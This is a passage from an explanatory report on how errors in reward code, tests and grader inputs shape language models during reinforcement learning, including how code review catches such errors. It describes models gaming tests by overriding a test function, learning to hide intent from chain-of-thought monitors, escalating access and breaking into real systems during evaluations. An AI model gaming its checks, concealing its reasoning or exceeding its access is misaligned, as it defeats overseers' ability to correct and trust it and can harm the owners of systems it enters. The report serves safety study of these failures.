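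Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems for 400 steps. Five runs used the original tests to determine the reward and five used the additional tests, with everything else the same. Zhang then used the additional tests to score all the trained models on 292 problems that were not in the training set.

The models trained with the stronger tests did 0.20 percentage points better than those trained with the weak tests. The 90% confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.74, well below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. Both sets of models improved on the starting model, so failed training does not explain the small gap. But the weak tests did inflate the reward during training, by 8.37 points compared with the stronger tests.

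The original tests passed many programs with real bugs, so the small gap is not explained by the tests making only trivial mistakes. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. About 48% had real bugs, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. The others failed for reasons such as faulty additional tests, inputs the problem did not allow, or time limits. In two other model families, the shares with real bugs were about 45% and 63%.

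Training did not make these wrong programs more common. Their share of the rewarded programs stayed level in two model families and declined in the third. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes, and the weak tests failed to catch them. A later 800-step experiment also found no increase, although it could have missed a modest rise in one of its two model families.

Zhang also tested a way to locate the weak tests before training, called a static leak audit. It has three steps:

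1. Generate 16 programs for each problem with the untrained model.
2. Run every program against both the original and the additional tests.
3. Among the programs that pass the original tests, calculate the share that fail the additional ones.

This share is the problem's leakiness. Leakier problems tended to have a larger share of false positives among the programs rewarded during training. The rank correlation between the two shares was 0.80, where 1 would mean that both put the problems in the same order. It was 0.81 and 0.70 in the other model families. On problems that the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Repairing the tests for 18 problems would have removed about half of the false positives.

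The audit needs a stronger set of tests to compare against, which developers often don't have. It can also miss weak tests when the untrained model rarely solves a problem, because few of the 16 programs then pass. Programs written during training exposed weaknesses in 74 problems that the audit had rated clean. The audit also doesn't predict how much harm will result from rewarding wrong programs, only where the grader will reward them.

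The finding of little harm applies to models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and to short problems. A larger model might pass the tests in ways that none of these models tried. Longer programs also have more places for errors that weak tests could miss.

### Why the results differ

The word rules and the weak tests both produced systematic false positives, but only the word rules did much damage. One difference is that writing "python" earned a reward on every question, whereas a wrong program that passes one problem's tests usually doesn't help pass the next problem's tests.

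Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) isolated this difference in *Wrong the Same Way* by training a network with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication questions. In every run, the grader accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer for each question. In some runs each wrong answer was specific to one question, and in others the same wrong answer was accepted for many or all of them.

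At the start of training, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. When each wrong answer earned reward on only one question, training reduced that share to 2.5%, and accuracy reached 97%. When the same wrong answer earned reward on every question, the share ended at 16% on average and accuracy at 84%, though results varied widely between runs. With larger updates, the universal wrong answer made up a much larger share of the rewarded answers.

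A network uses the same weights for every question, so an update on one question affects its answers to others. If the grader rewards a wrong answer on one question and rejects it on 63, the rejections make that answer less likely on every question, including the one where it is rewarded. If the grader rewards it on all 64, each question makes it more likely on the others. When Li and colleagues gave every question its own parameters, the number of questions sharing a wrong answer no longer mattered. The exponential formula for the best policy under a KL penalty does not predict that this number matters, because two answers with the same reward keep their relative odds.

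The experiment is far from a real training run, and the outcome depended on the size of the updates. At the two largest update sizes, even wrong answers that worked for only a single question became more common. Li and colleagues offer their explanation for the conflicting studies only as a hypothesis, but it suggests first fixing the mistakes that work across many prompts. In their experiment, two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to accuracies up to 38 points apart.

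### Rewarding a model for breaking its rules

A grader can also apply its criteria exactly as written and still reward behavior that the model learned to avoid in earlier training. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) studied this in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, using gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Their grader rewarded full and helpful answers to harmful requests disguised in a particular way, and penalized such answers when the request was in plain words. If refusing is the right response, this grader has a negative J on the disguised requests.

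In 60 training steps, the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% on new requests disguised in the same way, but barely rose on plainly worded ones. A safety test that used only plainly worded requests would have missed nearly all of the change.

Khursheed and colleagues also tested whether stronger earlier training could prevent this. They first trained versions of the model to follow written rules, including avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. These versions gave harmful answers to 60% of the disguised requests after 60 steps, and by 120 steps their rate was about the same as the original model's. Continuing to reward them for following the rules on some of the other prompts slowed the change further, but the rate still reached 65%.

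The earlier training did affect how the models reasoned. Of the rule-trained models' harmful answers, 92% included reasoning that the rules did not apply to the request, compared with 34% of the original model's.

In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained models in coding environments where cheating could earn the reward. They then tested the models on problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. The original model's cheating rate on one set of problems rose from 3% to 38%, and the rule-trained models also learned to cheat.

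The graders in these experiments were deliberately bad, and the model was fairly small. The results show how quickly a reward can override earlier training, but not how often developers reward such behavior by accident.

### Which grader changes are dangerous

The most dangerous change is one that gives full reward to a wrong or unwanted behavior that the policy already shows fairly often and can use on many prompts. If the behavior interferes with the task, as invented program output did, the policy may lose abilities it already had. If the behavior is compatible with doing the task well, as the word "Certainly" was, the policy is more likely to plateau. A change that rewards wrong outputs more than correct ones is dangerous even if the difference is small.

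Training usually tolerates random errors when J is well above zero, though not for some models and training setups. It also tends to tolerate false negatives that the policy can learn to avoid. For example, a grader that rejects answers with a trailing period only teaches the policy to leave out the period. Rejecting every correct answer in some subject is more serious, because the policy cannot earn a reward there. False positives that differ from task to task have done little harm so far, but the evidence comes mainly from small models.

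Gupta and Joshi report that reversing the meaning of rubric criteria cut a trained model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving criteria out lowered scores only gradually. In another experiment, researchers planted eight biases in model graders. The policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and did not exploit the other two. A short trial run could have missed the biases that took longer to exploit.

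These conclusions come from a narrow set of experiments. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. None of the 46 tested how grader errors affect training on long tasks that use tools, which are now common in post-training.

Developers also cannot tell from the reward alone which kind of change they have made. Suppose a grader goes from accepting 50% of outputs to accepting 80%, while the share of accepted outputs that are wrong rises from 10% to 50%. The reward rises by 30 points, but the share of all outputs that are both accepted and correct falls from 45% to 40%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives the general condition that correctness falls when the loss from a growing share of wrong outputs among those accepted outweighs the gain from higher acceptance.

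They also prove that more detailed logging cannot solve the problem. Two training runs can have the same grader, prompts and starting model, with every accepted output correct in one run and some wrong in the other. If the grader gives the same rewards in both, the updates and logs follow the same pattern too, so any alarm that uses only those logs must go off equally often in both runs. To find the wrong outputs, developers need information that the grader did not supply, such as an expert's verdict on a sample of accepted answers. In a language-model experiment, Moya and colleagues used such verdicts to correct the training updates, and correctness rose where it had been falling.

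## Environment code and what it passes to the grader

A grader scores whatever the environment gives it, so even a sound grader can reward the wrong behavior. An edit to the environment can cause this without changing the reward function. It may let the policy look up the answer or alter the tests, or it may give a judge model text that the developers never meant it to score.

### One coding task from start to finish

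Suppose the policy has to fix a bug in a program that reads dates. It works on a copy of the program's repository and explains the fix in a final message. Hidden tests check the code, and a judge model scores the explanation. An invented, simplified environment for this task might look like this:

```python
def run_task(task, policy):
    box = Sandbox()
    box.copy(task.repo, exclude=["hidden_tests", ".git"])
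    box.network = False
    rollout = policy.attempt(task.prompt, box, max_minutes=30)
    box.copy(task.hidden_tests)
    results = box.run("pytest hidden_tests")
    return reward(results, rollout.final_message)
```

When the environment loads the files, it leaves out the hidden tests and the `.git` folder, which stores other versions of the code and may include the official fix. If someone removes `".git"` from the exclusion list, perhaps because a tool needs the folder, the policy can copy that fix. The copy passes every test, so training reinforces searching the history instead of finding the bug.

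The next line disables internet access. A programmer might change `False` to `True` so that the policy can install a missing package, but this would also let the policy download the repaired program. The setting can also contradict the prompt. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four evaluations in which the prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration connected it to the open internet. The models gained unauthorized access to real systems. They received no reward because these were evaluations, but the same mistake in a training environment could have reinforced the break-ins. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents.

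Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model sometimes escalated its access during training when something blocked it, and that similar behavior had led to successful reward hacks. *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the model's system card, puts flagged cases at about 0.2% of training episodes. These cases included injecting commands and recovering hidden information.

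Changing a time limit can change which approach gets more reward. Suppose careful attempts, in which the policy checks its fix before finishing, succeed 80% of the time and quick ones succeed 50% of the time. If cutting the limit from 30 minutes to 10 stops half of the careful attempts before they finish, their success rate falls to 40%. Training then favors quick attempts, which still succeed 50% of the time, even though the tests and scoring haven't changed.

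The order of the lines also matters. The example code copies in the hidden tests after the policy finishes, overwriting any file the policy left in their place. If a programmer moves that line above the policy's attempt, the policy can read and edit the tests.

*Steering RL Training* measured the effect of a similar mistake. Its environment defined a function, `run_tests()`, which contained the test cases, and then ran the policy's code. If that code defined its own `run_tests()`, it replaced the original. The prompt gave the function's name but did not mention the loophole. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems for 200 steps. Before training, the model tried to replace the function in 0.09% of attempts. In every training run, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps.

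After training, the models cheated on about 79% of test problems. On another 14% they solved the problem but replaced the function anyway. Models trained without the loophole cheated about 0% of the time. Some replacement functions returned immediately, some printed results without checking them, and others contained wrong test cases that matched the model's wrong solution.

A behavior can therefore become common even if it is very rare at first. At a starting rate of 0.09%, a batch of 256 rollouts contains an attempt to cheat about once every four steps. If one rollout in a group of 16 cheats successfully and the other 15 fail, its advantage in GRPO is about +3.9 (leaving out a small format bonus). The smaller model in Clay and colleagues' film quotation experiment started at a higher rate but never learned the behavior, perhaps partly because only one exact quotation earned the reward,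 whereas here any function that never reports an error would earn it.

Environments often share code, so one flaw can affect many tasks. OpenAI reported in 2025 that a coding agent found two reward hacks during training that affected nearly all of its training environments. If Li and colleagues are right that mistakes do the most harm when they earn reward across many prompts, flaws in shared environment code deserve particular attention.

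Code that collects a rollout may also have to mark which parts of it the model should learn from. Anthropic made an error in this marking while preparing example conversations for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The examples were for supervised training, with no reward involved. They began with bad behavior that the developers had written in, and the model was supposed to learn only to report it. The blogger Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the company's explanation that a bug gave every assistant turn a weight of 1, so training also taught the bad behavior. The model became about twice as likely as Mythos Preview at a comparable stage to continue harmful text that someone else had written as if it were the model's own. Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted training from before the error.

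The last line of the example sets the graders' inputs. If a programmer replaced `results` with the policy's own summary of its tests, the policy would be rewarded for claiming success. Replacing `rollout.final_message` with the full transcript would add the policy's reasoning to the judge's input.

Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked its environments for reward hacks and for prompts that did not match what the reward favored. It found and fixed many problems, but it knows that some faulty environments still reached training, and it has not measured how many problems the check misses.

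### The wording of training prompts

The environment also supplies the prompt, and small changes in its wording can alter what a model learns from the same reward. In *Steering RL Training*, the standard prompt told the model only that `run_tests()` would evaluate its solution. When the researchers added that the function raises an error if any test fails, the trained model cheated about 21% of the time instead of 79%. They ran this version only once, and results in their setup varied a lot between runs.

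Prompt wording can also affect behavior outside the task. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which models trained to write insecure code that the prompts hadn't requested also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow fault leads to broad misbehavior. Other models trained on the same code, but with prompts that requested it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching, seemed normal in the standard tests. The researchers hypothesized that such a request explains the code without implying that its author is malicious.

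Inoculation prompting uses this effect on purpose. When developers suspect that the policy can cheat in an environment, they add a sentence to the training prompt saying that cheating is acceptable in this task, and they leave it out when people use the finished model. Cheating still earns the same reward, but it follows the instructions. They hope the model learns to cheat when told that it is allowed, and does not become dishonest in general. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic found in 2025 that the method substantially reduced emergent misalignment in its production reinforcement learning. Anthropic also used it for Mythos Preview, as a backup in case other checks missed a faulty environment.

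Inoculation prompting is less reliable at preventing the cheating itself. One inoculation prompt in *Steering RL Training* described passing the tests as the policy's "sole objective". After training, when such prompts were removed, some models rarely cheated, but others had learned to cheat almost fully. The wording that protected best also reduced coding performance the most. An inoculation prompt can also interfere with oversight. When Anthropic tested its training-run monitor, the monitor failed to flag one reward hack because the prompt had described it as permissible.

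Forbidding the behavior doesn't solve the problem if the grader still rewards it. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, told models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked the models not to exploit them, but they learned to do so anyway. By the reasoning behind inoculation, forbidding an exploit while rewarding it could be worse than saying nothing, because training then rewards disobedience.

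Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models can still show the unwanted behavior when given particular cues. They trained GPT-4.1 on harmless-looking answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, mixed with ordinary examples. A formatting instruction marked the biographical answers and also appeared in the test questions. Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler in 31% of responses. The researchers then inoculated the models by adding the sentence "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. This worked in nine of ten training runs, and seven of the models gave that name in at most 1% of responses when they had no system prompt. When the researchers put the training sentence back, the rate was close to 100%. Some models also claimed to be Hitler after instructions with a different or opposite meaning, such as "Never adopt any unexpected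 characters".

The models trained on insecure code requested for teaching showed the same pattern. GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt resembled the classroom requests from training. GPT-4o showed little of this effect.

These models learned from fixed examples. Dubiński and colleagues came closer to reinforcement learning by training GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers that it had generated itself. When given the training prompt, the model then gave misaligned answers to other questions about 12% of the time, compared with about 22% after training on another model's answers. Prompts that only resembled the training prompt no longer had any effect on GPT-4.1. Training on a model's own answers also reduced the problem in DeepSeek-V3.1 but not in Qwen3-32B, so it is unclear how much of it remains in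 production training.

Models usually train in many environments, and the sound ones can hide the effects of a faulty one. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, as in a coding task. A developer who tested the model only with ordinary questions would have concluded that the insecure code had done no harm.

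### Why graders should not see the reasoning

Many models write a chain of thought before they answer, and developers search it for signs of cheating. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe this as a unique but imperfect and possibly fragile opportunity to detect an intention to misbehave, and recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect this monitoring. In OpenAI's 2025 experiment, a monitor that could read the coding agent's reasoning very successfully flagged attempts to subvert the tests.

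If a grader sees the reasoning, training can teach the policy to leave out of its reasoning whatever lowers its score. Suppose four of eight rollouts cheat, and three of those four mention it in their reasoning. A grader that sees only the output gives all four cheating rollouts a score of 1, while a grader that also sees the reasoning gives 0 to the three that mention cheating. The advantages in the table omit GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

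| Rollouts | Reward, reasoning hidden | Advantage | Reward, reasoning visible | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cheat and say so | 1 | +0.50 | 0 | −0.125 |
| 1 cheats silently | 1 | +0.50 | 1 | +0.875 |
| 4 are honest but wrong | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.125 |

When the grader can't see the model's reasoning, training reinforces cheating but leaves the evidence in the reasoning. Passing the reasoning to the grader discourages open cheating and reinforces silent cheating more strongly. Zvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique* summarizes an OpenAI paper that found this in practice. Under enough training pressure, models learned to hide their intent in the chain of thought and still hacked their rewards substantially.

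A judge asked only to rate an answer may give a lower score after reading doubts or an admission in the reasoning, even if no developer intended this. A test suite that runs the code and ignores the text gives the same score whether or not the environment passes it the reasoning. The harm from exposing the reasoning therefore depends on the grader and on how many rollouts are affected.

### Anthropic's exposures

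Anthropic disclosed in its April 2026 risk update that a technical error had given reward code access to chains of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The error was confined to environments for office work, graphical interface use and a small set of science and engineering tasks. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes an earlier, separate error in Opus 4.6. It affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. In a run the size of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, that would be fewer than about 530 rollouts. Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning of an older model, Opus 4, to oversight signals, apparently because it had not decided whether to prevent this.

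In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic revised its figures and extended them to newer models. Zvi quotes these estimates of the share of episodes that exposed reasoning to reward calculations and then entered training:

| Model | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

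The new figure for Mythos Preview is lower than the original 8%, possibly because the August report includes only episodes that the model was trained on. Zvi describes the estimates as lower bounds. Anthropic acknowledged that it found more sources of leakage after believing it had removed almost all of them. According to a news report on the brokerage site Webull, new controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%.

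In April, Anthropic was uncertain but thought the exposure might have affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. By August, according to Zvi, the company believed the exposure had made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially harder to monitor. The evidence came from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a side task without revealing it. Anthropic did not find that the model's stated reasoning had become less faithful.

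Redwood Research argued that a second independent error showed that Anthropic's processes were inadequate. It suspected that many teams were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for making sure every environment kept the model's reasoning away from graders. It estimated that noticing the larger error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and that a process that caught most environments with such errors before training would have taken about two person-weeks. Its proposed checks include reading a random sample of grader inputs.

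The criticism was mainly about what such errors would mean for more dangerous models. If a company's tests are based on a mistaken belief about how it trained a model, the results can give false confidence. Redwood Research also acknowledged that Anthropic's risk report relied little on readable reasoning, and that Anthropic probably took more care with the more important parts of its safety plan. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guessed that Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models, largely because of Anthropic's training, but that these accidents are not the main cause.

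### How much did OpenAI's exposure matter?

In the same article, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding training pressure on its models' chains of thought. OpenAI then built a system to detect such pressure automatically, scanned earlier training runs and found that some of its graders had seen chains of thought too. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader that saw chains of thought scored 1.5% of rollouts.

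OpenAI concluded that accidentally giving graders access to the models' reasoning was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines the evidence for this conclusion. The access had no easily measured effect on the graders' rewards. OpenAI's monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can detect properties of a model's behavior, stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but did not repeat it for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

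Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI. It judged that the evidence removed 80% of the additional concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. The evidence made a large effect unlikely but did not rule out a small, consistent one. Graders with and without access to the reasoning agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly, but that comparison could miss a change in 1% of scores. Redwood Research guessed that the whole run might have covered ten trillion tokens. If 1.5% of those tokens were exposed and the exposure changed 1% of their scores, the rewards for 1.5 billion tokens would have been affected.

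The monitorability score might also miss the most important kind of change. Redwood Research imagined a model that mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the exposed rollouts, and a grader that lowers its score each time. This would affect only 15 in every million rollouts, yet the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. A monitor would probably still see the model plan a damaging action, but developers would have lost evidence that it had such a goal, and later models trained on its outputs could inherit the problem. Redwood Research estimated a probability of about 3% that training had suppressed this kind of evidence. OpenAI staff considered the imagined case unlikely but could not share their reasons.

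OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded reasoning. All but one exposed more samples to the grader than the training of any affected released model had. The experiments did not substantially change the properties that OpenAI measured. Redwood Research found this evidence compelling for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, but wanted similar experiments on rare admissions of bad intentions, which might disappear at a different rate. It said that OpenAI had answered its most important questions by adding information to the post, but that readers who did not trust OpenAI to report its evidence fairly would still need more.

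A model's reasoning may become less informative even if graders never see it. Redwood Research thought that training on earlier models' outputs, or the effect on reasoning of rewarding final answers, could plausibly matter more than OpenAI's accident. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (November 2026) found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase a model's control over what its chain of thought shows. Better pretraining also made models better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI expects these trends to make more capable models harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

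## What a code reviewer can and cannot see

Code review can cover the lines that pass a model's reasoning to a grader, set a reward weight or turn off a sandbox's internet access, because they are all ordinary code. Researchers have studied how well review works for commercial and open-source software, but none of the studies described here looked at reward code, so their results apply to it only by analogy.

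### How a review works

At Google, every change to the main codebase goes through review. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes the steps. The author edits the code, checks the diff and sends it to one or more reviewers. Automated checks run the related tests and flag style problems, and reviewers see the results alongside the diff. They comment on particular lines, and the author replies or revises the code. Once a reviewer approves, the author can add the change to the codebase. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) reports that Microsoft's review tool also shows the author's written description of the change.

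Most reviews are small and quick. Sadowski and colleagues analyzed about 9 million changes that Google reviewed between 2014 and 2016. The median change affected 24 lines, and more than 10% affected a single line. Fewer than a quarter had more than one reviewer, and half completed the whole process in under four hours. A one-line edit to a reward weight would not stand out among these changes.

Automated tests can confirm that a reward function returns the expected number for a given rollout. They don't train a model, so they can't show how a policy would change if trained on that reward.

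An early Google employee told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced code review mainly to make developers write code that others could understand. Review marked the change from a research codebase, suited to quick prototypes, to a production codebase. Reward code resembles both because researchers keep adjusting it, but it also shapes a product that many people use. Sadowski and colleagues did not interview research scientists, so their study provides little evidence about how review works for people who keep adjusting code in this way.

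### What reviewers find

Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers at Microsoft, and 44% of each group said their main reason for reviewing code was to find defects. The researchers then classified 570 comments from real reviews. Only 14% concerned defects, while 29% suggested improvements such as more readable code or the removal of unused lines. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 pointed out logic errors, mostly simple ones such as a wrong condition or a forgotten special case, and six concerned higher-level problems.

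Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) found a similar pattern when they counted defects instead of comments in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* They observed nine reviews at an engineering software company and 23 by university students, which together turned up 759 defects. About 75% made the code harder to understand or change but did not affect the software's visible behavior. About 20% of the defects found at the company were functional, meaning they could make the program fail. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* reports the same split of roughly 75 to 25 in more than 1,400 changes developers made during review.

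These shares partly reflect which defects were left by the time of the review. The company's developers had already tried out their code, which probably removed some of the functional defects. Trying out the code would not reveal a poorly chosen reward weight, because the program runs normally with any weight.

Sadowski and colleagues surveyed 44 engineers at Google, each about a change they had recently had reviewed. All 44 considered code review valuable in general, but only two said that the comments on their change had found a bug. Eight described the comments as unhelpful. Three of these eight had made small configuration changes, on which they said review had less impact, but such a change can be the most important one in a training run.

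The developers whom Bacchelli and Bird interviewed said that the hardest part of reviewing is understanding why the author made the change. In the survey, 91% of respondents said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which is usually deeper. Respondents also thought that finding defects required more understanding than any other purpose of review. The reason for changing a reward weight often lies in the results of earlier runs. A reviewer who has not seen those results can check that the new number is in the right place, but has little basis for judging whether it is a good choice.

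### Whether reviewers notice security flaws

A security flaw can leave a program working for ordinary users while letting an attacker misuse it with an unusual input. Many grader flaws are similar, except that the policy being trained finds the unusual input by trial and error. Experiments on security review therefore give some idea of how often a reviewer would notice this kind of grader flaw.

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them professional developers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' vacations. One of the two versions contained an SQL injection, a textbook flaw that lets a user's text act as a database command. The other accepted requests for negative amounts, which users could exploit. The researchers also planted an ordinary bug in both versions, and about half of the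 participants found it.

Of the 80 reviewers given code with the SQL injection, 52 found it. Only 14 of the 66 given code with the missing check found that flaw. The researchers then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming it, and let those who had missed it look again. On the second look, 13 of the remaining 28 found the SQL injection, but only 7 of the remaining 52 found the missing check.

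A second experiment tested what happens when reviewers know from the start what to look for. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people code that wrote passwords to an error log and protected stored passwords with an outdated method.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged passwords | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
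| Look for security issues | 41 | 46% | 61% |

Adding a checklist did not significantly improve results further, even when every item was relevant to the code. One participant who had not been told to look for security issues missed the outdated method and explained that "there would be some separate security assessment". A reviewer of a reward change could make the same assumption about evaluations after training.

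The participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code, so the exact rates may not hold inside a company. Still, the difference was large enough to suggest that reviewers would find more problems if asked how a policy could earn the reward without doing the task. But a general warning did little to help participants find the missing check, which has no textbook pattern to recognize. By the same reasoning, reviewers should find it easier to spot a reward that encourages flattery, a well-known problem, than one that encourages mentions of goblins.

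### More code and thinner review

AI tools have increased the amount of code that needs review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. It reached the goal ten months later, when it attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

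The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle, and the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

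The typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, and approved about twice as many pull requests without comment. Late in the study, the company also began approving some changes automatically.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, and He and colleagues see no evidence of a sudden drop in quality. They caution that counting these reversals misses many defects. The measure would be especially weak for reward code, because a team undoes a change only after connecting it to a problem. That can take months, as it did when OpenAI connected its models' goblin habit to a reward.

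*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the open-source repositories of 224 organizations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that had no traceable AI involvement. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traceable AI involvement, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific accounts may explain it. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", apparently people who run many coding agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Companies keep most of the reward code for their commercial models private, and its review rate could be higher or lower.

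Reading AI-written code may also take more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. He et al. found no increase in rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of developers had used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review. The results did not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of handling large amounts of code. Interviews suggested this is partly because a heavy load of pull requests leads developers to adopt AI review in the first place.

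None of these studies measured how accurately AI reviewers detect defects. An AI reviewer could have advantages for reward code, because it can read every file that uses a changed function and a team can instruct it to consider the reward in every review. But if it receives only the diff and the surrounding code, it has to predict how the policy will respond to the change, as a person would.

### Four edits to one reward function

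The invented reward function shown earlier gives 1 point for a correct answer, up to 0.5 for meeting the rubric's criteria and 0.1 for using exactly one answer label. Suppose a reviewer receives four separate edits to it. The first changes a plus to a minus:

```diff
- return correct + W_RUBRIC * rubric + W_FORMAT * formatted
+ return correct - W_RUBRIC * rubric + W_FORMAT * formatted
```

A careful reviewer can see that the function now deducts points for meeting the criteria, which is a mistake unless the rubric lists faults. The reviewer can also predict which way training will push the policy, because the highest reward now goes to a correct, labeled answer that meets none of the criteria, probably one with no explanation. Only a training run would show how far the policy moves in that direction and whether leaving out the explanation also makes its answers less accurate.

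The second edit triples a weight:

```diff
- W_RUBRIC = 0.5
+ W_RUBRIC = 1.5
```

With the old weight, a wrong answer could earn at most 0.6 and a correct one always earned at least 1. With the new weight, a wrong answer that has a label and meets all four criteria earns 1.6, while a correct answer that has a label but meets only one criterion earns about 1.48. A reviewer can therefore calculate by hand that some wrong answers now score higher than some correct ones. How often that happens depends on which rollouts the policy produces for the same prompt.

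The table shows the advantages for the same four rollouts as in the earlier example, again without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Rollout | Answer | Criteria met | Original | Sign flipped | Weight of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 2 of 4 | +0.40 | +0.65 | +0.15 |
| B | correct | 4 of 4 | +0.65 | +0.40 | +0.90 |
| C | wrong | 4 of 4 | −0.35 | −0.60 | −0.10 |
| D | wrong | 2 of 4 | −0.70 | −0.45 | −0.95 |

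For this group, neither edit reverses the direction of any update. Training still reinforces the correct answers, so accuracy could rise after both edits without revealing a problem. The flipped sign is harmful because it favors A over B, although B has the better explanation.

A flipped sign is easy to notice in a single edited line, but harder to notice when the edit breaks a line somewhere else. For example, a programmer might refactor a helper function so that it returns a penalty as a positive number instead of a negative one. If a line in another file still adds the result to the reward, the penalty becomes a bonus. The diff shows only a sensible change to the helper, not the line that is now wrong, because nobody edited that line. OpenAI's 2019 sign flip also came from a refactor.

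The third edit rewords one of the rubric's criteria:

```diff
- Corrects any false assumption in the question.
+ Responds respectfully to any false assumption in the question.
```

If an edit to the judge model's instructions removes the requirement to correct a user's false assumption, a reviewer can see the change and might suspect that a polite reply accepting the assumption would now pass. The reviewer can't tell from the text whether it would. The judge may still require a correction or may accept any courteous answer, and its verdicts could vary with the topic. Even if the judge accepts agreement, training will reinforce it only if the policy produces it often enough. The author could honestly describe the edit as an improvement in tone.

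The last edit gives the judge an extra field:

```diff
- marks = judge(task.prompt, text, task.rubric)
+ marks = judge(task.prompt, text, task.rubric, rollout.messages)
```

The author may want the judge to see earlier turns of the conversation. The reviewer can tell that the judge will receive more text, but not whether that text includes the policy's chain of thought. That depends on what another file puts into `messages`, which a careful reviewer can look up. The answer can change later if the team switches to a model that writes its reasoning into the same field, because the judge would then receive the reasoning without any further edit to the reward function. A run could show whether the extra text changes the judge's marks or the policy's reasoning, though OpenAI's investigation of its own exposures suggests that small effects would be hard to measure.

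### Coding errors and misjudged rewards

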